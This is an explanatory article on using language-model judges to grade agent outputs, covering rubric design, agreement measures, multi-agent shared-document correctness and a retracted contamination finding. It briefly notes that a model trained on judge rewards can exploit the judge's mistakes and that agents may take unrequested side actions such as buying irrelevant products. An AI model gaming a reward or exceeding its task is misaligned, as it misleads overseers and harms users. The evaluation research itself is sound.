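# Using language models to judge whether agent outputs are correct, and where human evaluation is still needed

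## What a model judge is and what it is asked to decide

A model judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade the output of another system. It receives the output, some context (usually the task that produced it) and a criterion, and it returns a verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two candidates, or a yes or no. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The criterion normally comes from a rubric, a written set of criteria that either a person or a model can apply. Developers first used judges to grade chatbot replies and summaries. They now also use them to grade agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a database, and teams of agents that share one project.

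The procedure fits in one line. In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), You, Cai and colleagues write it as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the output under evaluation, $C$ is everything else the developer supplies, including the rubric, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The model can use facts outside $x$ and $C$ only if it learned them in training. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, treats a fixed model and a rubric together as a particular evaluator, so editing the rubric changes what the evaluator measures. A score therefore depends on both the model and the rubric.

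### The forms a judge takes

The simplest judge scores one output at a time. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, built for news summaries. Its prompt tells the model to rate one summary on one measure. The scale for coherence runs from 1 to 5, and under the prompt's definition, a coherent summary should build "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information about a ...". The prompt then lists grading steps, which the model drafted beforehand, followed by the article, the summary, and a form with one blank to fill in.

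In a worked example, Liu and colleagues asked a model to rate the coherence of a news summary. The article was about a row between Paul Merson and the footballer Andros Townsend, whom Tottenham had brought on seven minutes before the end of a draw, but the summary had Merson coming on instead. It scored 2.59. Models tend to answer in whole numbers and to favour one of them, so Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it and added up the results. The final score doesn't show whether the model marked the summary down for naming the wrong man. A developer who wants to know whether a summary is accurate has to ask the model to judge that specifically.

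Other judges compare two outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that tells the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain itself briefly, and finish with a letter for the first answer, the second, or a tie. In one of the paper's questions, a man buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. One assistant put the total at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4, the OpenAI model serving as the judge, picked the second answer and supported it with the sum 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. The right total is $280, so both answers were wrong, but the prompt had no letter for that verdict. GPT-4 found the right total when the researchers gave it the question on its own.

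Giving the judge a known correct answer to compare against, called a reference answer, helps with this sort of error. In 20 judgments of maths answers, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times when the prompt also contained a solution it had worked out separately beforehand. GPT-4 could get that solution wrong, but some tasks come with a reference solution. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge receives the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, and scores ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to the terminology.

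*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) adds the checklist, which splits a broad question into narrow criteria that the judge decides one by one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. For a support agent handling a refund, the judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The guide recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting a judge answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess when it lacks information.

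The choice among these forms depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 comparisons per question, and among a hundred systems it takes 4,950. Scoring each output separately avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise preferences if the judge model changed.

### Why developers turned to judges

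Older automatic graders compare the text of an answer with a reference text. Exact matching works when a question has one answer that can be written only one way, but otherwise it can easily reject correct answers. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing published research, Anthropic found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark. Its score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

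Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE are looser. They count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so a summary that copies the reference but reverses one fact can score higher than a correct summary that is worded differently. Liu and colleagues compared such scores and their own GPT-4 judge with human ratings of coherence, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The overlap score ROUGE-L reached 0.128 and the GPT-4 judge reached 0.582, which is far better but still leaves considerable disagreement with the human ratings.

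Hand-written rules for grading agents have the same problem. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 runs by web agents and compared their labels with those from the benchmarks' official rules. The rules' recall, the share of expert-labeled successes that they also marked as successes, was 55.9%. For example, a rule may accept only one listing on a shopping site when another would have served the user just as well.

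Human graders can handle answers that are worded differently, but they are slow and cost money. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions. Collecting votes this way is too slow for a training run that needs grades continuously.

Much of the early reputation of model judges comes from the same study. Its question set, MT-Bench, covers writing, maths, coding and other subjects in two-turn conversations. GPT-4 agreed with the human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%, which the study summarised as "over 80% agreement". Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its preference after the two answers swapped places. When both are counted as ties, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. On either count, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often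 as they agreed with one another. Agreement also depended on which systems GPT-4 was comparing, rising from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, which is most of what anyone wants to know about a travel blog post but not about a database migration.

### Where judges work now

Benchmarks use model judges for the parts of a task that a program cannot check. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on administrative work in healthcare, uses GPT-5.4 to grade 521 subtasks, or 30.7% of the total. The benchmark's developers checked the judge on 30 subtasks it had passed and 30 it had failed, and 112 of 120 human reviews (93.3%) matched the judge's verdicts.

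A judge's verdicts can be used as rewards in training. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a judge compare two responses criterion by criterion and turns the results into a reward for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. A judge's consistent mistakes do more damage here than on a leaderboard, because the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

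A judge can also check work while it is still in progress. In a 2026 Anthropic tutorial, a grader checks an agent's draft against a rubric and sends it back for revision because it cites a press release where the rubric requires a 10-K, the annual report that American companies file with their regulator. The agent then finds the 10-K.

The best survey evidence on deployed systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of practitioners about agents in production or pilot use. About 52% used a model judge, 74% relied on human checks and 39% combined the two. In some teams, the judge scores live responses and doubtful ones go to experts. The percentages are a rough guide to current practice, because the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents, and the survey closed in October 2025.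 They suggest that most teams did not let a model alone decide whether outputs were correct.

### What changes when the output comes from an agent

A chatbot's output is text, and the judge can see all of it. An agent produces both a trajectory and a final state. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during the task. The final state, or outcome, is what the task leaves in the world outside that record. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent's last message reports a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

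A program that can inspect the final state can answer that question without a judge. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench compares the final database with a correct copy and passes the agent only if they match. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) trains its rubrics against checks of this kind, so that a judge given only the trajectory can predict the result when running the check would be too costly or unsafe. Such a judge does not inspect the final state, so a fluent trajectory can mislead it.

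Agents may also do things nobody asked for, such as buying several irrelevant products along with the requested one, so Lù and colleagues had their experts record side effects separately from success. Judges had difficulty identifying these. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, flagged side effects with a precision of about 7%, where precision is the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right. Stronger models may well do better, but the result shows that fair accuracy on success doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on every other question in the same prompt.

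Agents that work together also have shared state, which is the documents or data they all read and write. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a paper on a system for coordinating such agents, describes four of them fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. One agent writes a migration script and another writes tests, both after reading version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. Before they finish, a third agent changes the description to version 4, which specifies SQLite, a different database system. The first two keep working from version 3. No error appears, and the script and the tests each make sense on their own, but both are written for the wrong database.

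A program can catch this by comparing the version each agent read with the current version, and S-Bus rejects the write if the two differ. This is a structural check, which a program can make without interpreting meaning. Whether the rewritten script and tests then fit together is a question of coherence. Whether they do the right thing is a question of semantic correctness, which means that what an output says or does is right, whatever its wording. Developers bring in a model judge or a person for these two questions because comparing version numbers can't answer them.

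### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

Suppose a judge receives only the outdated script and tests from Khan's example and returns "coherent" in each of ten runs. Its reliability, the consistency of its verdicts on the same material, is perfect. The verdict is also true, since both documents describe PostgreSQL. But if the developer takes the verdict to mean that the agents' work is correct, it lacks validity, because it doesn't measure what the developer says it measures. The property a measurement is meant to capture is called its construct. In this case the judge measured coherence instead of the construct the developer wanted, which was correctness.

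In the terms of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error reduces a judge's reliability and systematic error reduces its validity. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) ran its judge several times and took the majority verdict, which is a sensible way to reduce random error. Repeated runs don't correct systematic error, so ten more on the PostgreSQL documents would return the same verdict.

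Researchers usually test a judge against human labels, people's verdicts on the same outputs, and recall and precision are two of the standard measures. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports both for one business agent, counting completed tasks as the positive cases and using independently reviewed labels as the standard:

| Who reviewed | Precision | Recall |
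|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% |
| Human alone | 51.3% | 73.1% |
| Judge and human together | 71.4% | 76.9% |

The judge missed nearly half of the completed tasks. The human reviewers found more of them, but about half of the tasks they marked as complete were not. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ranking is tentative, but the result is a reason not to treat any single human verdict as the truth. Chehbouni and colleagues also argue that agreement with human ratings supports a judge's validity only if the ratings measure what they are intended to measure.

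Raw agreement can also be high by chance. Two graders who each pass nine outputs in ten at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, a judge with written grading notes reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. Khan compared a judge with a human on whether an agent had used a document it claimed to have used. Kappa was 0.93 on the 93 clear yes-or-no cases and 0.69 across all 400 cases under a more lenient count. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached a kappa of only 0.46 on the same rubric, mostly because they applied different cutoffs to borderline cases.

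## Defining a correct outcome when agents share text

To measure a judge's accuracy, we must first decide which outcomes count as correct. This is harder when several agents edit shared documents at the same time, because each may be working from text that another has since changed. Database designers faced the same problem decades ago, when many users began to read and write the same records. Researchers studying teams of agents often start from the definition of correctness used in database theory.

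### What counts as correct in a database

A transaction is a set of reads and writes that belong together, such as a transfer between two bank accounts. Running transactions one at a time is safe but slow, so databases let them overlap. An overlapping run counts as correct if it is serializable, meaning it gives the same result as running the same transactions one after another in some order.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for coordinating agents, gives an example with two tasks. One sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and the task that changes x goes first, the result is x = 4 and y = 2. In the opposite order, it is x = 2 and y = 4. Both results are correct, because the definition doesn't prefer one order to the other. But if both tasks read 8 before either writes, the result is x = 4 and y = 4, which neither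 order can produce. A program can check this by running both orders and comparing the numbers.

Databases rarely need to rerun transactions to check a run, because a record of what each transaction read and wrote is enough. Whenever two transactions touch the same item and at least one of them writes to it, a program draws an arrow from the one that acted first to the other. If the arrows don't form a loop, the run is serializable. They form a loop in the overlapping run above, because each task read a number before the other task changed it. The test also flags some runs that happen to end correctly.

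Lyu and colleagues require that, in a correct run, each agent sees at every read what it would have seen at its place in some serial order, and that every object ends up as that same order would have left it.

One measured failure occurred on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (an image is the packaged copy of a program that the cluster runs). One agent had to find and repair the affected services, and another had to prepare a canary (a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic) for one of them. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the canary agent copied the bad image before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. The repair agent's final check had listed the canary, but the agent treated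 it as outside the incident.

Neither serial order produces that outcome. If the repair comes first, the canary copies a good image. If the canary comes first, the repair agent finds it and fixes it too. The outcome is therefore wrong by definition, and a program can detect it by comparing two image names.

Overlap is a bigger problem for agents than for databases because agents are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a database transaction takes microseconds, while a model may reason for minutes, which gives other agents time to change what it has read. They argue that many failures that look like poor communication between agents are really conflicts of this kind.

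### Why the definition does not carry over to text

To apply the database definition to a shared document, someone has to decide whether the final text is equivalent to one that some serial order would have produced. Image names can be checked for an exact match, but two migration plans can use different words and mean the same thing, or differ in one word and require different databases. Deciding whether two plans are equivalent therefore requires a judgment of meaning, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

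Randomness also makes the comparison harder. In an experiment from the S-Bus preprint, Khan gave GPT-4o-mini 45 pairs of conflicting edits and asked it to merge each pair twice with the same prompt. For two thirds of the pairs, the two merges shared fewer than 60% of the distinct words that appeared in either. One model and one prompt don't establish a general rate, but the result shows that a serial run can fail a word-for-word comparison with a repeat of itself. Each serial order therefore allows a range of texts, and deciding whether a text falls within that range requires judging its meaning.

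Serializability also assumes that each transaction is correct when it runs alone. A bank can test its transfer routine for this, but an agent may write a bad plan even when it works alone. Agents that take turns perfectly can therefore leave a document full of contradictions that still meets the database definition of correctness.

When agents share text, a program can still log their reads and writes, such as an agent fetching version 3 of a document, whatever the document contains. Definitions of correctness for agents therefore tend to fall back on the structure of those reads and writes. S-Bus fell back on this kind of definition during peer review.

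### How the circle forms

Early drafts of the S-Bus paper defined a conflict as a pattern of reads and writes that produced a final state "outside every valid goal trajectory". Reviewers objected that this was circular. Khan accepted the objection, since there is no agreed way to decide which trajectories are valid when the state is ordinary language.

The trouble becomes concrete as soon as someone tries to measure how often conflicts do harm:

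1. The researcher calls a conflict harmful if it leads to documents outside the set of valid outcomes.
2. No program can list the valid outcomes, so the researcher counts an outcome as valid if a model judge accepts it.
3. The judge rejects some of the documents that come out of runs with conflicts, and the researcher presents those rejections as evidence of harm.

Write $d$ for the final documents of a run with a conflict, $V$ for the set of valid outcomes and $J(d) = 1$ for a verdict of acceptance. The first two steps then combine into

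$$\text{harmful} \iff d \notin V \iff J(d) = 0$$

This scheme defines a conflict as harmful if the judge rejects the outcome, so the rejection can't also be evidence of harm. Every conflict would count as harmful if the judge rejected everything, and none would if it accepted everything. Neither mistake could be detected from within the scheme.

A control group helps to some extent. Suppose the same judge rejects 40% of documents from runs with conflicts and 10% from runs without them. The conflicts have then changed something that affects the judge's decisions, which might be contradiction, length, or repetition. To call the difference harm, the researcher needs separate evidence that this judge's rejections depend on what the documents mean.

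Khan solved the definitional problem by removing consequences from the definition. Under the new definition, which doesn't use the word "valid", a conflict occurs when two agents read the same version of a document, each prepares a change, and both commit their changes against that version without rereading the document after the first commit. A program can determine from the log whether this happened.

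Read literally, that covers two agents writing to one document. In the previous section's example of the outdated database description, the agents read one document and wrote to others, so S-Bus's other rule, which compares versions, has to be applied. After S-Bus rejects the PostgreSQL migration script, the agent rereads the description and rewrites the migration for SQLite.

The rule gives the right result in this case, but it would also have rejected the script if the new version of the description had only corrected a spelling mistake, or if the script's commands happened to work in both databases. The rule can also miss contradictions, because two agents can each read the latest version of everything and still write things that contradict each other. Khan acknowledges that S-Bus prevents structural conflicts but can let semantic ones through.

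A similar confusion arises with systems that guarantee only that all copies of a document will eventually match. Four agents can hold identical copies of a plan that won't work, and Yang and colleagues object that such a guarantee "conflates convergence with semantic correctness".

### What the structural count measures

The clearest structural result in the S-Bus preprint comes from a planning task in which four agents design a data pipeline. Each agent writes a document for one part (ingestion, transformation, storage or monitoring) and reads all four documents. The parts depend on one another. For instance, the storage design has to match the format that the transformation step produces. Khan ran 80 trials, half with conflict control and half without, across eight settings ranging from healthcare to online advertising.

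The server counted a commit as outdated if the agent making it had read a version of another agent's document that was no longer current. Without conflict control, 590 of 639 commits (92.3%) were outdated. With conflict control, 0 of 638 were.

The zero confirms that the software works as designed, because S-Bus refuses any commit that would have added to the count. The 590 is more informative because it shows how quickly agents fall out of date when they all write at once, but the rate stayed between 90% and 94% across settings, which Khan attributes to the shape of the task. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a follow-up paper (Khan, 2026), reports a related measure for three workflows. Outdated writes appeared in all 100 sessions where an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either changed it, in 35 of 100 sessions of a three-agent support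 pipeline, and in 1 of 100 sessions where one agent waited for another's plan. Khan designed the first and last workflows to produce roughly these results.

None of these numbers measures how many of the resulting documents were good. Khan did not measure whether the 590 outdated commits made the pipeline designs incoherent. Khan considered using a model judge for this but decided against it because nobody had validated the judge for that purpose. That was the right decision, but it means the count, though precise, measures something narrower than most readers will have in mind.

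The count also depends on what the server can record. It logs an agent's fetches, but agents often rely on text already in their context from earlier in the conversation. On one coding workload, only 26.1% of the documents agents used at a given step were fetched during that step. The log of earlier fetches can account for much of the rest, but an agent will still pass the check if it fetches the latest version of a document and then reasons from an older one in its context.

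### Three experiments on coherence

In three other experiments in the preprint, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the final documents were coherent. It was also the main model behind the agents, which raises a separate concern that the judge may share the agents' errors. The table lists the judge's verdicts.

| Arrangement | Verdict | Conflict control or fresh information | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own document | Coherent | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
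| Four agents write one document | Consistent | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Four agents write one document | Contradicted | 90 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| One document, one agent may use an old copy | Corrupted | 203 of 500 (40.6%) | 145 of 499 (29.1%) |

When each agent had its own document, Khan concluded that conflict control makes no difference to meaning. The four agents worked on separate parts of a software fix, such as the query code and the tests, so they had few chances to contradict each other.

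Khan concluded that conflict control does harm when all four agents write to one document. The tasks were rebalancing an investment portfolio, updating a patient record and designing a programming interface. Without control, later writes replaced earlier ones, and a quarter of the attempted edits survived. Agents whose edits were refused under conflict control tried again, and 53% of edits got in. The document could then state that equity was 65% of the portfolio and, a few lines later, that it was 60%.

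This explanation is plausible and doesn't depend much on the judge, since keeping more incompatible edits would naturally produce more contradictions. The result also illustrates that edits can be applied in order and still conflict in meaning. S-Bus accepted an edit only if it was made against the current version, so the writes formed a clear sequence, but the judge still found contradictions in all 90 documents.

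If conflict control had no effect, all four consistent documents would still come from the same condition about 12% of the time by chance. The gap between 90 and 77 contradicted documents is much less likely to be due to chance. Nine of the uncontrolled runs were neither consistent nor contradicted, so the judge must have had some intermediate verdict available. Khan describes the figures as results from a corrected setup with "non-empty shard seeds, real judge input" (a shard is one of the shared documents), which suggests that in an earlier version the documents started out empty and the judge did not see the real text. A judge will usually return a verdict on whatever it receives, so a mistake like that can go unnoticed in a table of results.

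In the remaining experiment, four agents worked on one document in 20 coding tasks. In half the runs, one agent stopped fetching updates after the fifth step and relied on a copy from the beginning. Khan expected this to cause more corruption, but the judge found less. The difference was 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 17.4), so it is unlikely to be noise. Corruption was lower in ten tasks, higher in six and the same in four.

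Khan's explanation, given after the result was known, is that agents that all see the same current text tend to propose the same next step, so their edits duplicate each other, while the agent with the old copy goes back to earlier work and adds variety. That may well be right, but it is equally possible that the judge marks documents as corrupted when they are merely repetitive, in which case fresh information did no real damage. Reading a sample of the rejected documents would help to tell these explanations apart.

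This reasoning is circular. If the stale runs had scored worse, the judge's verdicts would have counted as evidence that outdated information does harm. When they scored better, the result was attributed to how the agents shared the document, and the verdicts were not questioned. Without an independent check on the judge, there was no principled way to decide whether the higher scores came from the sharing or from errors in judging.

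### Why two perfect scores settle little

The score of 300 out of 300 in both arms is the hardest of the three results to interpret, although it looks the strongest. Equal perfect scores could mean that conflict control had no effect on coherence, or that the judge never noticed incoherence in this kind of material.

Some arithmetic makes the point. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that really are incoherent and $r$ the judge's recall for them. Assume that the judge never flags a coherent output. It will then flag a share of outputs equal to

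$$q \times r$$

With zero flags in 300 outputs, we can be 95% confident that the incoherence rate multiplied by the judge's catch rate is below about 1%. If the judge catches 90% of incoherent outputs, at most about 1.1% of outputs were incoherent, and Khan's conclusion holds. If it catches 10%, as many as 10% of outputs could have been incoherent. If it catches only 1%, the result is compatible with any level of incoherence. The same reasoning applies to each arm, so the two arms could differ considerably in incoherence without the judge detecting it.

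Everything therefore depends on $r$, which nobody has measured for this rubric. Khan acknowledges that no human experts checked the judge's coherence verdicts and calls this "the single largest evidential gap" in the results on meaning. The human check of S-Bus's document-use rubric doesn't show that the judge can recognise incoherence. Khan plans a human study of 100 items.

In the shared-document experiment, the same judge model returned many negative verdicts, so it does not approve everything. But two incompatible percentages in one document are easy to spot. It is harder to notice that a migration script and a database description in separate files assume different databases, because the judge has to compare the files and know which commands belong to which system. High recall on the first kind of conflict is therefore weak evidence of high recall on the second.

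An easy way to test the judge would be to plant known faults. A tester could give it the PostgreSQL script and the SQLite description from Khan's motivating example and see whether it flags the mismatch. If it caught most of a few dozen such cases, the result of 300 out of 300 would be informative.

The two arms may also have hardly differed to begin with. Agents committed 79.9% of the time with conflict control and 80.7% without it. If few agents acted on outdated text that mattered, even a perfect judge would have found no difference between the arms.

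### Tests that run

The definition stops being circular if something other than the judge decides which outcomes are valid. For code, a program can often do that. Yang and colleagues describe one agent that writes a file calling a function named `f_A` while another agent renames the function to `func_A`. Each agent does its own job properly, but the program fails when run, so nobody needs to judge whether the two files are compatible.

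Khan chose tasks in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, partly because each bug comes with acceptance tests that don't depend on how the agents coordinate. Those tests could have been used to judge at least part of coherence, but the three experiments above used the judge instead.

Tests have to come from outside the run. In the PostgreSQL example, one agent wrote the test fixtures from the same outdated description that misled the agent writing the migration. Because those fixtures share the migration script's mistake, they could let it pass. Tests also can't check shared text that never runs. One of the four documents in the Django example contains review notes, and no test will reveal that a note recommends something the code no longer does. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe success. For code it may mean passing all tests, but for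 collaborative writing it may mean text without contradictory edits. That leaves open who decides whether edits contradict each other.

### Typed data

Another option is for agents to share less prose. If the database type is a field that can hold only "PostgreSQL" or "SQLite", a program can compare the field with what an agent assumed. Khan found that the shared documents in common test setups mostly contain narrative plans in English, and proposed a new benchmark whose documents contain code, database queries and schemas.

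The follow-up paper gives an example with a date. An agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. While it is drafting, the traveller changes the date to 21 June, and the agent then books the 14th. Khan defines this kind of error with two conditions. Agent $i$ reads an item, agent $j$ writes to it, and agent $i$ then commits its own work:

$$t_i^{\text{read}} < t_j^{\text{write}} < t_i^{\text{write}} \quad \text{and} \quad v_i^{\text{read}} \neq v_j^{\text{write}}$$

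Here $t$ is the time of each event and $v$ is the value read or written. The second condition excludes cases where someone rewrote the item without changing it. This works well for a date, but any rewording of a paragraph of prose makes the values differ, so for prose the condition excludes almost nothing.

Even with clean values, the definition doesn't establish harm because, as Khan concedes, an agent with the new value might have written the same thing anyway. The share of flagged mismatches that changed an agent's decision ranged from 0% for an agent that produced its part independently to 100% for one that assessed other agents' work. A raw count of mismatches therefore overstates the damage, by an amount that depends on which agents are in the team.

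Typed fields are still useful because a judge doesn't have to interpret the facts they hold. But some information will usually stay in prose, such as the reasons for choosing SQLite and whether the rest of the plan respects that choice.

### Constraints fixed before the run

For CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks and built a second task to conflict with each. For every pair, they wrote constraints by hand that accept a run only if its outcome matches that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. In the canary case, the canary must end on the good image and be fully configured. The constraints don't depend on a model's judgment of the result, so a failure means the same thing for every coordination method.

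Each method ran ten times on each pair. Agents without coordination satisfied the constraints in 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of running the agents one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast.

CoAgent assigns the agents an order at the start and lets them run at the same time. When an agent changes something that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent's model then judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. For example, the canary agent learned that the image had changed and corrected one setting without rebuilding the canary. In five of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to its task.

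Lyu and colleagues also prove that CoAgent's runs are serializable, but the proof assumes that agents make this decision correctly and that the tasks are well posed, meaning that whichever agent goes first, the others can still start from a state that suits their task. These are large assumptions for text. If one agent is told to recommend PostgreSQL and another to recommend SQLite, the assignment is at fault, and somebody has to understand both instructions to notice. The guarantee therefore still depends on a judgment of meaning, which the definition of correctness avoids.

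This is not circular because the constraints do not depend on the agents' judgment. Lyu and colleagues could count the five mistakes because the final state showed them. S-Bus's coherence experiments had no such independent standard, so a mistake by the judge would have looked like a finding.

*Agentic Transaction* puts a model inside the check in another way. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes to validate an agent's output partly by the model's confidence, which it calculates from the average log probability of the output's tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time:

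$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to the $k$th of $n$ tokens. This measure may catch low-confidence output. But a migration script that faithfully follows an outdated description can be as probable, token by token, as a correct one, so confidence needs the same outside check as any other verdict.

Fixed constraints take work to write, and ten pairs of tasks with two agents each is a small test. The constraints also cover only what their writers thought to include. That is manageable when the outcome is an image name or a calendar entry. For a long design document, a writer could require every section to name the same database, but couldn't list in advance every way two sections might disagree.

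### Human labels

People can supply the standard for outcomes that tests, fields and constraints don't cover. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a study of whether teams of agents act consistently, used reference labels in two of its experiments that people had assigned independently. With such labels, a researcher can check whether a judge's verdicts are wrong and estimate recall, which the 300 perfect scores don't establish.

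The labels have to be independent of the judge. They are not fully independent if annotators see the judge's verdict first or receive outputs it has already filtered. Annotators also need a definition of incoherence that they can apply. A reviewer who counts duplicated work as incoherent would describe S-Bus's fresh and stale runs differently from one who counts only contradictions, even if both read the documents correctly.

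## How a rubric can ask the wrong question or omit the defect

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still produce a misleading score if the criteria measure something other than the property the developer cares about, or if no criterion covers the defect. In the measurement-theory terms that Chehbouni and colleagues use, the first is a problem of discriminant validity (the scores reflect some other construct) and the second is a problem of content validity (the criteria leave out part of the construct). A more capable judge would not fix either problem, because it would only apply the same criteria more accurately.

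### A judge that counted reports of errors as errors

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew the main finding of its earlier version, which was that agents in a team made more false statements when each agent saw everything its teammates wrote. The earlier version called this contamination, meaning that one agent's false belief spreads to the others.

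In the experiments, three agents planned a trip. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and local conditions. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and told it to repeat its details in every update. In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In the other, which Rodrigues calls full broadcast, each agent's output went to the other two.

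The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received one output and six true facts about the trip: the destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and length. It listed the facts that the output contradicted. Under its instructions, any incompatible statement counted as a contradiction. An output's score was the share of the six facts that the judge flagged. With broadcasting, the average score rose by 0.265 (95% confidence interval 0.225 to 0.305), from 0.289 to 0.554. These figures come from an unpublished revision of the study. The runs behind the first version saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them.

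Rodrigues gives the example of a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The planner has the right destination and has caught a teammate's mistake, but the judge flags the sentence because Lisbon is incompatible with the true destination. The judge followed its instructions, which were to count whatever agents mentioned, but the study claimed to measure what agents assert.

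If this mismatch had raised the scores in both conditions equally, the comparison might still have been valid. But broadcasting shows agents more of each other's mistakes, which gives them more to report, so broadcasting, the variable being tested, also increased the measurement error.

### Separating assertions from reports

For the new version, Rodrigues wrote a rubric that gives each fact in each output one of four labels:

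- **Asserted wrong:** the output states a wrong value as its own or plans on it.
- **Attributed:** a wrong value appears only as what another agent or record says, or as one side of an open conflict.
- **Asserted correct:** the output addresses the fact, and every value it gives is compatible with it.
- **Absent:** the output does not address the fact.

If two labels could apply, the judge uses the one higher on the list. It therefore labels an output that books a hotel in Lisbon "asserted wrong", even if the output mentions Barcelona elsewhere.

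Let $H_A$ be the share of facts labelled "asserted wrong" and $H_T$ the share labelled "attributed". The original instructions counted both, so they measured mentions, $H_M = H_A + H_T$. The same sum holds for the difference between two conditions:

$$\Delta H_M = \Delta H_A + \Delta H_T$$

The change in mentions equals the change in assertions plus the change in attributed reports. A study that measures only mentions can't show which of the two changed.

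Three models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled all 1,832 saved outputs, and the majority decided each label. Rodrigues had fixed the analysis plan before the first call. For the trips planned by Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the results were:

| Measure | Effect of broadcasting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge's flags | +0.265 | 0.225 to 0.305 |
| Mentions, re-scored | +0.1996 | 0.1522 to 0.2470 |
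| Attributed reports | +0.2204 | 0.1531 to 0.2877 |
| Assertions | −0.0208 | −0.0458 to +0.0041 |

The new judges found most of the original effect when their labels were scored the old way, so the original judge had not simply been careless. But the increase consisted of outputs that attributed the wrong destination to someone else. The planner and the advisor wrote 50 of the judged outputs under broadcast. The majority of judges found that 49 of them did this and that the other gave only the correct destination.

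Some arithmetic shows how completely reports can imitate contamination. The planner and the advisor write five of the eight outputs that the judge scores in each trial, and a wrong destination affects two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If every one of their outputs mentions both wrong values, the score rises by

$$\frac{5}{8} \times \frac{2}{6} \approx 0.208$$

The measured contribution from their reports was 0.204. The score was almost at its maximum for these two facts, even though neither agent had adopted the error.

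A developer who used the original score to choose between communication methods would have wrongly favoured agents that ignored or quietly corrected their teammates over agents that pointed out the conflict. Two other methods, in which agents exchanged summaries instead of full outputs, raised attributed reports by only 0.019 and 0.015, so on the original score they looked much safer than broadcasting.

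### What remains unsettled

An effect near zero could also occur if the judges never applied the label "asserted wrong". Rodrigues checked this by comparing runs with and without the planted errors, and the assertion score was 0.12 higher in the runs with errors. Nearly all of that difference came from the booking agent, which had been instructed to state the wrong values. The check therefore doesn't show that the judges would recognise when a teammate adopts a wrong value. The main result also comes from only ten broadcast trials.

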